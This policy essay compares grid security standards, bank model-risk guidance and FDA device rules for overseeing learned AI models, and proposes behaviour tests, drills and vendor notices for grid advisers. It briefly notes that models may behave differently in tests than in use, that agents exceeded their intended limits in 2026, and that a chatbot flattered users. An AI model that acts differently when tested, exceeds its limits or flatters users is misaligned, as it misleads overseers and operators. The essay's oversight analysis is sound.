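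ChatGPT is a general consumer product, and a utility can buy more control than it offers. OpenAI and other vendors let business customers choose a fixed, dated version of many models, which removes most of the risk of a surprise update. The vendor will eventually retire that version and the utility must then move to another, but it can choose a date and test the replacement first. CIP-010 does not require a utility to ask for a fixed version.

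### When prompts, tools or data connections change

A language model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the written instructions it receives along with each question. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt to reduce the flattery before restoring the old model. A utility's administrator could similarly change "recommend load shedding only as a last resort" to "recommend load shedding early". The model and its program would stay the same, but the advice in an emergency could be very different. CIP-010-4 does not list prompts among its baseline items, so the administrator would need approval only if the utility had chosen to treat the prompt as custom software.

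A new tool or data source can matter as much. If a utility connects its adviser to a different weather service, the adviser may receive temperatures from an airport instead of the substations, and its forecasts may change even though both services are accurate. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* gives the example of a vendor switching on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier. CIP-010-4 would catch this if the feature arrived as a new software version or opened a port, but not if the vendor enabled it from its own servers.

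CIP-015, the coming rule on monitoring internal networks, will help with some of these cases. *A Tale of Two Baselines*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, distinguishes CIP-015's record of normal network behaviour from CIP-010's record of software and settings. The monitoring could reveal an AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) suddenly contacting an unfamiliar server inside the protected network. It is unlikely to detect a rewritten prompt, because the adviser would keep exchanging similar messages with the same computers.

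Testing an AI agent after every change would reduce the risk but not remove it, because models may behave differently in tests than in use, and agents exceeded their intended limits in several incidents in 2026.

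## How banking and medical device rules handle learned systems

CIP-010 is a security rule for the electric grid, so it misses most drift in a model's behaviour. Bank and medical device regulators also care whether a model's answers are right. If safeguards on behaviour fit their rules well, the poor fit on the grid comes from relying on security rules. If the same gap appears in all three industries, it is more likely a weakness of mapping AI safeguards onto existing rules at all.

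### What regulators advise banks to do

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, flag payments that look fraudulent and estimate how much a portfolio could lose. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7 on the risk that such a model is wrong or misused. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

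A bank that installs a learned model to predict which borrowers will default first enters it in an inventory, with enough detail for managers to understand the risks. The bank then judges how much depends on the model, based on its purpose and the amount of business it affects, so a model used to price a large mortgage portfolio gets more scrutiny than one used to schedule branch staff. A CIP impact rating, by contrast, depends on the facility, regardless of what the model is used to decide.

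Banks normally validate a model before first use. Reviewers examine its design, data and assumptions and check that it performs as expected. The agencies want "effective challenge", meaning review by people who understand the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

Once the model is running, the bank compares its predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If the model gives each of 100,000 loans a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 2,000 defaults. If the loans default independently, the standard deviation is

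√(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44.

A count of 2,200 would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected count, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Real loans tend to fail together in a recession, so the bank would also check whether the economy had changed. Either way, it would know that the model's predictions no longer fitted its customers.

The bank also watches for changes in its products, clients and markets that could make the model less accurate. If performance falls outside its limits, the bank may adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one. This monitoring can catch drift even when the model's files have not changed.

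The same principles apply to a model from a vendor. The vendor may refuse to share its code or training data, but the bank can still compare the model's predictions with its own customers' behaviour.

These practices fit the control-room adviser much better than CIP does. Behaviour testing is central to the bank guidance but had no functional match among the CIP rules. The guidance also covers model inventories and checks on the quality of a vendor's product, both of which CIP matched only in part.

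### Guidance without a penalty

The bank guidance has much less legal force than CIP. Under SR 26-2, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who found that a bank had never validated its default model would therefore have to link the lapse to such a violation or practice before criticising the bank.

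The OCC and FDIC have since defined "unsafe or unsound practice" for enforcement purposes. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026) presents the August rule as part of an effort to focus examiners on material financial risks and compliance with the law. Regulators may find it hard to act on safety grounds against a model that treats some customers badly without threatening the bank's finances, though consumer protection laws could still apply.

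The 2026 revision is looser in other ways too. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. They withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk as well, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

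There is a reasonable case for flexibility, since a small bank with one simple model gains little from a validation department and a fixed list of steps could encourage checkbox compliance. But a bank under pressure to cut costs can more easily drop a practice that its examiner can't require. A utility that mapped its AI safeguards to rules like these would find close matches for many of them but few penalties for omitting them.

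### Generative AI is outside the guidance

SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore applies to the default model but not to a language model that summarises loan applications. The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management. They also plan to ask the industry for information on AI models, including generative ones, according to KPMG (2026).

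In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The framework uses the current administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". It is itself a kind of mapping, since under it examiners should consider how AI affects existing risks, such as credit and operational risk, rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk.

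The framework has sixteen components, some of which fill gaps in CIP. The OCC suggests making controls stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It also mentions arrangements for suspending a system and continuing without it, which resemble the human override that fits poorly with CIP.

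None of this is enforceable. The framework tells examiners what they may consider, and it creates no new requirements for banks.

By June 2026, bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). By October, regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

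Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use their existing tools to check that AI systems operate safely. But the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Both could be right, since examiners may know what to ask but have little power to act on the answers.

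### What happened at JPMorgan

There seems to be no public study of whether banks that follow the guidance closely have fewer model failures. Such a study would be hard to do because bank examination findings, much like CIP penalties, are confidential.

The best-known failure came in January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7, when JPMorgan Chase approved a new model to estimate how much its investment office could lose on its trades. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the reviewers may have rushed under pressure from that office. A spreadsheet used in the calculation also divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimate of volatility. The office lost about $6 billion that year.

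The model's low risk estimate made large positions look more acceptable, although the model did not choose the trades. JPMorgan had a model review group and a formal approval, so an auditor who checked only whether a review had taken place would have found one. But the reviewers lacked the independence needed for effective challenge. Rules about performance can therefore become checkbox compliance too, although this case alone doesn't show how often this happens.

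### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical device rules have more force because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most AI devices before anyone can sell them. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker generally has to make another submission before changing it significantly, which is awkward for a model that could improve with every new batch of data.

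The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve
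- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against fixed pass marks and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

The plan also limits what the maker can do with an improved model. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company has permission to retrain a hospital monitor to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can predict that a patient will become unstable, whereas the old one could only detect instability. The company can't advertise the new ability under its plan because the plan contains no test for it.

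If a new version misses its pass marks, the maker can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. The agency also asks whether makers will have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version if an update causes problems.

The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves, and suggests that makers limit how far such a model may change. A program that retrains every night could in principle operate under one plan, as it could under a single approval in CIP-010-5, but the FDA's reviewers would examine how the maker tests the model's accuracy.

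### An update to a lung-scan model

One example is Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 along with a change plan. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, it uses the first version's method.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested the old and new versions of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version had to keep its accuracy significantly above fixed minimums. The plan also set a ten-percentage-point margin for how much worse it could be than the old version.

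| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | 30% |
| Patients without the disease whom it ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | 80% |

Version 2 identified 3.6 percentage points more of the sick patients than the old version did, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The update passed because the lower bound, −1.2, was above the threshold of −10.

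This test can also pass a slightly worse model. If version 2 had identified three fewer sick patients instead of three more, the interval would have been roughly −9.1 to +1.2, which is still above −10. The fixed minimum gives some protection, because that model would probably have failed it at the usual 5% level. It would have identified 31 of the 83, and a model with a true rate of only 30% would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

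The evidence that version 2 is better is weak. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The test did show that the update was not much worse, which was all it was meant to show.

Both versions identified only 11.8% of the patients who had the disease but whose lungs still worked nearly normally. A model can therefore pass a test of average performance and still do poorly in the cases where doctors most need help, like the control-room adviser in ice storms.

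The maker's staff took part in the study, which reused the patients from the test of version 1. Reusing patients makes the comparison precise, because any difference in results comes from the software. But a maker that tests many updates on the same patients may gradually fit its software to them, a problem the FDA asks makers to guard against.

### How many devices have plans

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of them used generative AI. The vendor IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI terms and warns that it is incomplete.

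Few makers use change plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so the process seemed accessible, and that the researchers could not identify what was discouraging the rest. Public information was also incomplete, covering all the elements the researchers looked for in only 72% of the plans.

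A maker without a plan can still update its model, but a significant change requires a new submission. If the maker leaves the model alone instead, it could become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

The FDA can authorise an AI device without a test on patients. Of the 1,247 AI devices on an earlier version of the agency's list, 1,195 (96%) went through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. This route requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which often doesn't take a new clinical study. The law review article *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) questions why the agency considers so many AI devices equivalent to older ones.

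*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

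This is a useful warning about early failures, but it doesn't prove that missing tests caused the recalls. Makers may skip clinical studies for the kinds of device that would be recalled more often anyway. Large companies with many customers may also discover more faults than small ones. A scanner that contains an AI model can be recalled for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers could do this study because the FDA names each recalled device, whereas nobody outside NERC could do the same with CIP violations.

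### Monitoring after sale

Like CIP-010, the FDA's change plans apply only when someone changes the device. If the patients change instead, only monitoring can detect the drift.

The FDA has encouraged but not generally required monitoring of AI performance. In 2025 it issued draft guidance on plans for detecting data drift and responding to safety problems once a device is in use, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In its change plan guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will track a device's performance, detect when it declines for a particular group of patients, and respond to unexpected errors. Drift could also trigger retraining of the model.

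Device makers must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but these reports can miss many of a model's mistakes. If a model fails to detect early lung disease and the doctor agrees with the result, the patient may get the correct diagnosis two years later from someone who never knew software was involved. The FDA recognises part of this problem and asks makers how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as reportable events.

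Monitoring every device closely would be expensive. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, proposes concentrating monitoring on AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and whose errors could seriously hurt patients. Ordinary safety reporting would cover the others. This is sensible if regulators can identify the unpredictable devices in advance, but a model that behaves predictably in one hospital may not in another.

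### The three regimes compared

| Question | CIP standards | US bank model guidance | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they regulate? | The security of grid computers | Models that produce estimates, except generative AI and agents | Medical products, including their software |
| Who validates? | The utility tests security controls, and auditors check its records | Qualified reviewers, inside or outside the bank | The maker tests, and the FDA reviews the results before sale |
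| What triggers a new review? | A change to recorded software, ports or patches | Poor performance, new conditions or a new use | A significant change that no authorised plan covers |
| What outcome data reach the regulator? | Cyber incidents, but nothing on the quality of advice | None routinely under the guidance, though examiners can ask | Test results before sale, then reports of injuries and malfunctions |
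| Are they binding? | Yes, with fines | No, but regulators can act on unsafe practices | Yes, though the guidance on change plans is advisory |

The grid's lack of a test for the quality of advice is a problem with security rules. Bank and medical device regulators already oversee accuracy, so anyone mapping AI safeguards onto either industry's rules would find a good match for behaviour testing.

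None of the three columns has rules written for generative AI, which is outside the bank guidance, absent from the FDA's list, and not addressed by any CIP rule. Regulators in all three also see little of how models perform after approval. A change plan can reduce what the FDA sees, because the maker keeps the test results for each planned update in its own files instead of submitting them. These gaps suggest that mapping tends to work best for the technology the rule-writers had in mind.

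Of these three regimes, only the FDA's has binding requirements that cover how well a learned system performs, and it applies them mainly at authorisation. CIP is also binding but mostly doesn't cover performance, and the bank guidance that does is optional.

### What could move to the grid

A utility could copy several of these practices even if it has few failures to study. It could list each model's purpose and known limits, as banks do, and have an engineer who did not build the model review it, with the power to delay its use. It could test a vendor's model on its own data even if the vendor kept the code secret. The bank agencies also advise assessing models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. Doing so would help a company whose solar plants all use one control model.

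The utility could also set pass marks like the FDA's for its control-room adviser. Before an update, it could run the old and new versions on 300 past situations it had chosen, and reject the new one if it did worse than a limit set in advance. Engineers would have to agree on the right action in each situation. Fibresolve's researchers had a surgical tissue sample for 94.7% of their patients, but the utility would need a simulator to judge actions that its operators never took.

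Outcomes analysis suits grid forecasts even better than it suits loans. A utility that forecasts demand every hour gets 8,760 results a year, each within hours or days. A bank may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The utility sees actual demand whether or not its forecast was right. Because neighbouring hours resemble each other, the 8,760 forecasts amount to fewer independent tests, but they are enough to reveal a persistent error quickly.

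The method works much worse for emergencies. Fibresolve's test needed 83 patients with the disease to estimate a difference to within about five points. A utility that has four severe ice storms a year would need more than 20 years to record 83 of them. Banks have a similar problem with financial crises, because data on 100,000 loans from a calm decade are of little use in predicting how a model will perform in a crash.

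Medicine can make up for the shortage by combining old records from many places. The Fibresolve patients came from a collection that researchers assembled between 2005 and 2018, and lung disease looks much the same on a scan now as it did then. Storm records from 2005 would be a weaker test of the adviser, because the grid now has far more solar panels, batteries and data centres.

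## What a mapping would need in order to reduce harm

The control-room adviser is hard to test because ice storms are rare, but engineers can limit the damage from its mistakes without knowing why it makes them. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when it detects a short circuit, whether the cause was lightning, an operator's error or a model's advice. Supporters of sector rules can therefore reply that auditors don't need to understand the adviser if the rest of the system can withstand bad advice.

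If other protections stopped nine in ten of the outages in the opening example, the expected loss from bad advice would fall from $1 million to $100,000 a year, even if the adviser did not improve.

### Protections that don't depend on the model

NERC's operating, training and protection standards already require many of these protections.

| Protection | How it limits the harm from bad advice | NERC standards outside CIP |
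|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | They cut off faulty equipment, often within a fraction of a second | PRC-005 on testing, PRC-023 on settings |
| Operating limits | Operators keep flows and voltages low enough to survive the sudden loss of a line or power plant | TOP-001 |
| Certified operators | A trained person can reject a suggestion | PER-003 on certification, PER-005 on training |
| Manual fallback | Staff can keep running the grid when their usual tools fail | EOP-008 on the loss of a control centre |
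| Hard limits on commands | A simple device blocks any command outside a fixed range | No general requirement |

TOP-001 also requires transmission operators to assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes. If an operator followed a bad suggestion at 2:03 and overloaded a line, the next assessment should reveal the overload by 2:33, even if nobody suspected the adviser.

Hard limits suit systems that act without an operator. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a group of industrial-control suppliers, describes how engineers set such limits on some extremely high-impact systems. The control software was too complex for anyone to prove what it would do, so the engineers enclosed it in a simpler logic device they could test completely. The International Society of Automation (ISA) hosted the group but has not adopted the briefing as its official position.

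A similar device around a learned voltage controller could prevent a transformer's tap changer from moving more than four times an hour. It would stop the back-and-forth movement in NERC's example of an attack on AI, and would work equally well if bad training data caused it.

NERC already regulates the behaviour of one kind of automation, the remedial action scheme. Such a scheme detects predetermined conditions, such as the loss of a particular line, and responds automatically, for example by shutting down a generator. Under PRC-012, the owner must have the area's reliability coordinator review the scheme before installing it or changing its function. The owner must also test it periodically and help analyse what happened whenever it operates or fails to operate when it should.

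PRC-012, NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, sets a precedent for behaviour testing that a mapper who looked only at the CIP standards would miss. But it doesn't cover advice to an operator, and NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes controllers that remotely switch capacitors for ordinary voltage regulation.

TOP-010 also comes close. It requires transmission operators to set criteria for the quality of the analysis in their 30-minute assessments and to address any problems. The standard would apply to a learned model that performed this analysis, but not to one that only suggested what to do next.

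### Errors that can still get through

Relays are much better at stopping short circuits than moderate overloads. PRC-023 generally requires utilities to set relays on major lines so that they don't trip at or below 150% of the line's four-hour rating. A relay that disconnected a slightly overloaded line could push its power onto neighbouring lines and overload those too. If a bad suggestion raises the flow on a 1,000 MW line to 1,200 MW, the relay won't trip, and an operator has to correct the overload.

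Errors that take effect slowly can stay within every limit until it is too late to fix them without disruption. A demand forecast that is 500 MW too low does not trip any relays in the morning, but it may leave the grid short of reserves in the evening. Operators could then prevent a wider collapse by cutting power to some customers.

The ISA-hosted briefing describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An operator follows an AI assistant's advice on how much power an electric vehicle charging station may draw. The advice relies on a wrong day-ahead forecast, and the local line overloads and disconnects. The operator could have rejected the advice, but the software that set the charging limits did not check them against live grid readings.

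Errors shared by many utilities are harder to contain, because operating limits usually allow for the loss of only one major component, or a few that could plausibly fail together. Suppose 20 utilities use advisers that each have a 2% chance of giving dangerous advice in a certain kind of storm. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five advisers fail in the same storm is about 1 in 26,000. If all 20 utilities use one vendor's model and it fails everywhere for the same reason, that chance rises to 1 in 50. Each utility's risk is 2% in both cases, so no utility could detect the difference by studying its own adviser.

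Human review provides less protection when operators come to rely on the tool. Suppose 2% of the tool's suggestions are dangerous and a wary operator catches 80% of those, so 0.4% get through. Two years later, the vendor has halved the rate of dangerous suggestions to 1%, but the operator has rarely seen the tool fail and now catches only 20% of them. Dangerous advice now gets through 0.8% of the time, twice as often as before.

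Control rooms have relied too heavily on software before. In August 2003, alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed, and operators didn't realise for more than an hour. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. The grid reliability standard TOP-010 now requires utilities to have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm system fails, but an AI adviser that gives bad advice may appear to be working normally.

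ERCOT expects machine learning to help operators decide faster in critical moments, when they have the least time to check its suggestions.

### Proposals from Idaho and the ISA group

The physical protections leave enough risk that a utility also needs safeguards on the model. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, matches the strictness of those safeguards to the consequences of failure. Demand forecasting is in the moderate tier because people have hours to correct a forecast. Generative AI that recommends actions to control-room operators during complex events is in the highest tier, alongside fully autonomous control.

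The workbook includes questions about whether operators can take over without restarting the system, whether the system returns to simple rules when its outputs go outside expected bounds, and who has the authority to switch the AI off. For critical functions, it suggests using models of different designs or keeping a traditional control system running as a backup. Different designs would make shared errors less likely, provided the models didn't all learn from the same flawed data.

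Jones and colleagues stress that these questions are not a compliance checklist, but they cite NERC rules beside several questions, including CIP-007 beside the one about manual override. CIP-007 can support monitoring of the system, but it doesn't require an override.

The workbook's risk score can also understate a severe harm. A utility rates nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and adds the ratings. A total of 15 or less counts as low risk. Suppose an AI error could kill a line worker without cutting off any customers. The utility might give it 5 for safety, 3 for equipment damage, 3 for cost and 4 for reputation. The total is 15, so the utility could skip the deeper analysis that the workbook requires for medium and high risks. A better rule would require that analysis whenever any rating reached 5.

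The ISA-hosted group proposes a "bright line" based on CIP impact ratings. On high-impact systems, generative AI could advise operators, but a person, called the "command broker", would make every decision. Other machine learning could act on its own if it were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, because engineers can test deterministic models more reliably. On low-impact systems, generative AI could take limited actions without approval.

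This rule is easy to inspect, since an auditor can check whether a model can send commands. But a deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time. The group's own charging-station case involved a conventional machine-learning forecast and a human decision, so the rule would have allowed it. The freedom for low-impact systems could also let 20 small solar plants run the same faulty model.

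### Five additions to the rules

Each of the following additions addresses an error that the existing protections can miss. The hours are illustrative.

| Addition | What it would catch | Likely cost | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural acceptance tests | Bad advice in severe but foreseeable conditions | 1,000 hours to prepare 500 cases, plus a simulator | Regional Entity engineers, by rerunning cases |
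| Review triggered by measured performance | Drift and slow forecasting errors | Low for forecasts, higher where engineers must judge the advice | Auditors, from dated predictions and outcomes |
| Notice of vendor model changes | A hosted model that changes while the utility's files stay the same | Contract work, and a new test after each notice | Auditors, by comparing notices with the vendor's release history |
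| Reports of AI errors that are not attacks | Faults that several utilities share | A few hours per report | NERC and the Regional Entities, by comparing reports |
| Practised operation without the tool | Operators who can no longer manage without it | 320 hours a year for 40 operators | Auditors, by watching a drill |

Preparing the test cases would cost about $77,000 and the drills about $25,000 a year, at the $77.30 an hour that FERC assumes for CIP record-keeping. A simulator could cost much more. Jones and colleagues put advanced training simulation in the second most expensive of their four cost classes, and demand forecasting in the cheapest. But PER-005 already requires simulation training at utilities responsible for the most critical operating limits, so some utilities could adapt equipment they already have.

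For a forecast, the performance trigger could be a 30-day average error above 1.5 times the error the utility originally accepted. In the earlier data-centre example, the daily error jumped from 2% to 5%. The 30-day average would pass the 3% trigger on the 11th day, whereas two years of CIP-010 file checks found nothing. A much lower trigger would catch smaller errors but could also set off a review after every hot spell, and staff might come to treat the reviews as a formality.

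Requiring vendors to notify utilities of model changes would extend CIP-013, which already requires utilities' purchasing plans to address how vendors will notify them of security incidents. But CIP-013's requirement to carry out the plan doesn't cover the actual contract terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. A useful rule on model changes would have to let auditors check both.

Error reports also have a good precedent in PRC-004, which applies whether or not an attacker was involved. When a breaker opens, the relay's owner generally has 120 days to determine whether its protection system worked incorrectly. If it did and the owner finds the cause, the owner must normally plan a correction. An AI version could require a report whenever following the AI's suggestion would have broken an operating limit, even if the operator rejected the suggestion. This definition would leave less room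 for judgement than CIP-008's "attempt to compromise", which utilities have interpreted in very different ways.

EOP-008 provides a model for the drills. It requires utilities to run a yearly test of their plan for losing a control centre, including at least two hours of operation with the backup. This test may not reveal reliance on the adviser, because the backup centre could have its own copy. In an AI drill, operators would handle a simulated ice storm with the adviser switched off everywhere.

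### A requirement that tests behaviour

CIP-010 tells utilities to check that a change hasn't weakened their security controls. A requirement in the same style that tested the adviser's behaviour could read:

> The utility shall test each version of a learned model before that version advises on or controls transmission in real time. Any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources creates a new version. The test shall use at least 500 independent cases of severe operating conditions, chosen in advance. A version fails a case if its output would put equipment outside an operating limit or would miss an overload present in the case. The utility shall keep a version out of service if it fails more than one case, and shall repeat the test if the model's average prediction error over 30 days exceeds 1.5 times the level the utility accepted.

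The wording covers any model that operators use in real time, so a utility couldn't avoid the test by moving the adviser to its office network. A model that retrained itself every night would need a nightly test, but a computer could run the same cases automatically.

A model with a true failure rate of 1% in such conditions will fail five of the 500 cases on average and has a 4% chance of passing. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 91% chance of passing. A test that allowed no failures in 300 cases would be about as hard for the 1% model to pass, but it would reject the 0.1% model 26% of the time.

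An auditor could check the requirement in four steps:

1. Compare the test dates with the software logs and the vendor's notices to find any version that went into service untested.
2. Review the 500 cases to make sure that they aren't small variations on one storm, and compare the simulator's results with records of real storms.
3. Run 50 new cases that neither the utility nor the vendor has seen, and use a separate power-flow calculation to decide which suggestions break a limit.
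4. Compare the test results with the live record, especially suggestions that operators rejected.

The hidden cases matter most because a vendor could otherwise fit its model to the known ones. Fifty cases are too few to confirm a 1% failure rate, but a model that fails 10% of new cases would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 50. Because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time, the auditor should run each of its cases more than once.

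NERC might do better to put this requirement in its operating standards than in CIP, because the auditors would need to understand power flows and the test has little to do with intruders.

### The EU AI Act

A sector regulator is best placed to write and inspect such a test because it knows the operating limits. But NERC can't bind a company that only sells software, and according to the ISA-hosted briefing, the same suppliers also serve many industries with no comparable regulator. A general AI law can apply to those suppliers directly.

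The European Union's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to design it for human oversight, make it log events automatically and document how it works. The supplier must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. A supplier with customers in many countries could notice the same fault in all of their systems, while each grid operator would see it only in its own. The Act doesn't bind a utility in Ohio, but the utility could benefit if its vendor sold the same product in Europe.

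Under the Act, AI used in electricity supply counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", meaning one that directly protects infrastructure, people or property but is "not necessary in order for the system to function". *Being Accountable is Smart* (Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues, 2024) argues that this distinction doesn't suit a power grid, where voltage control both protects the system and keeps it running. A learned voltage controller could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though CIP-002 would easily cover it at a major substation. The paper proposes additional EU legislation for the power grid.

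The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines keep the high-risk category narrow. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an infrastructure system must meet several conditions together to qualify. But the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that human involvement doesn't rule out high-risk status, because the decisive factor is the system's intended purpose. A supplier therefore couldn't exempt an AI system that advises control-room operators just because they make the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the interpretation.

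A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for electricity supply to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards weren't ready. By October, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards the high-risk rules need, which covers quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until they finish, suppliers lack an agreed way to show that a grid model is accurate enough.

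In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems. Volkova and colleagues worry that the Act covers too few grid systems. Both criticisms could be right, since the Act could place heavy duties on a fire alarm controller and none on a voltage controller.

### The White House accord

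Developers and any outside auditors they admit can examine a general-purpose model before its release, but grid auditors and utilities cannot. Before a utility connected a new version to anything, the developer or those outside auditors could test whether it agrees too readily with its users, the fault that OpenAI's release checks missed in GPT-4o.

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

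- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, but the experiment in Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid their own auditors, independently supports the concern.

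The accord also covers only some of the models that matter to the grid, since many forecasting and control models come from specialist vendors or the utilities themselves. A developer's auditor would be unlikely to know that a particular line in Ohio overloads when ice knocks out the one beside it.

### Combining them

The best division of work would give each body the tests that only it can do well. Developers and their auditors would look for general faults before release. Suppliers would compare failures across their customers. Utilities would test the model on their own networks and practise operating without it. NERC would inspect the results and penalise utilities that skipped the work.

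This would help with the 20 solar plants that share a control model. A developer's auditor may not know that these plants exist, but the plants' supplier knows they run the same version and could warn them all at once. If the supplier also had to tell NERC, grid operators could keep extra reserves until the supplier fixed the fault.

The drawback is that a vendor might have to prove the same thing to three sets of auditors. A utility could reasonably accept a supplier's test report in place of part of its own test, but only for the conditions the report covers. An Ohio utility couldn't use a good result from a German network in summer to predict what the model would do in an ice storm.

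North America has no binding duty on vendors comparable to the EU's, and the accord is voluntary. NERC could still partly make up for this by barring utilities from using a hosted model in real time unless its vendor agrees to fixed versions and advance notice of changes. A vendor that wanted to sell to any registered entity would then have to offer those terms to all of them, including small utilities with little bargaining power.
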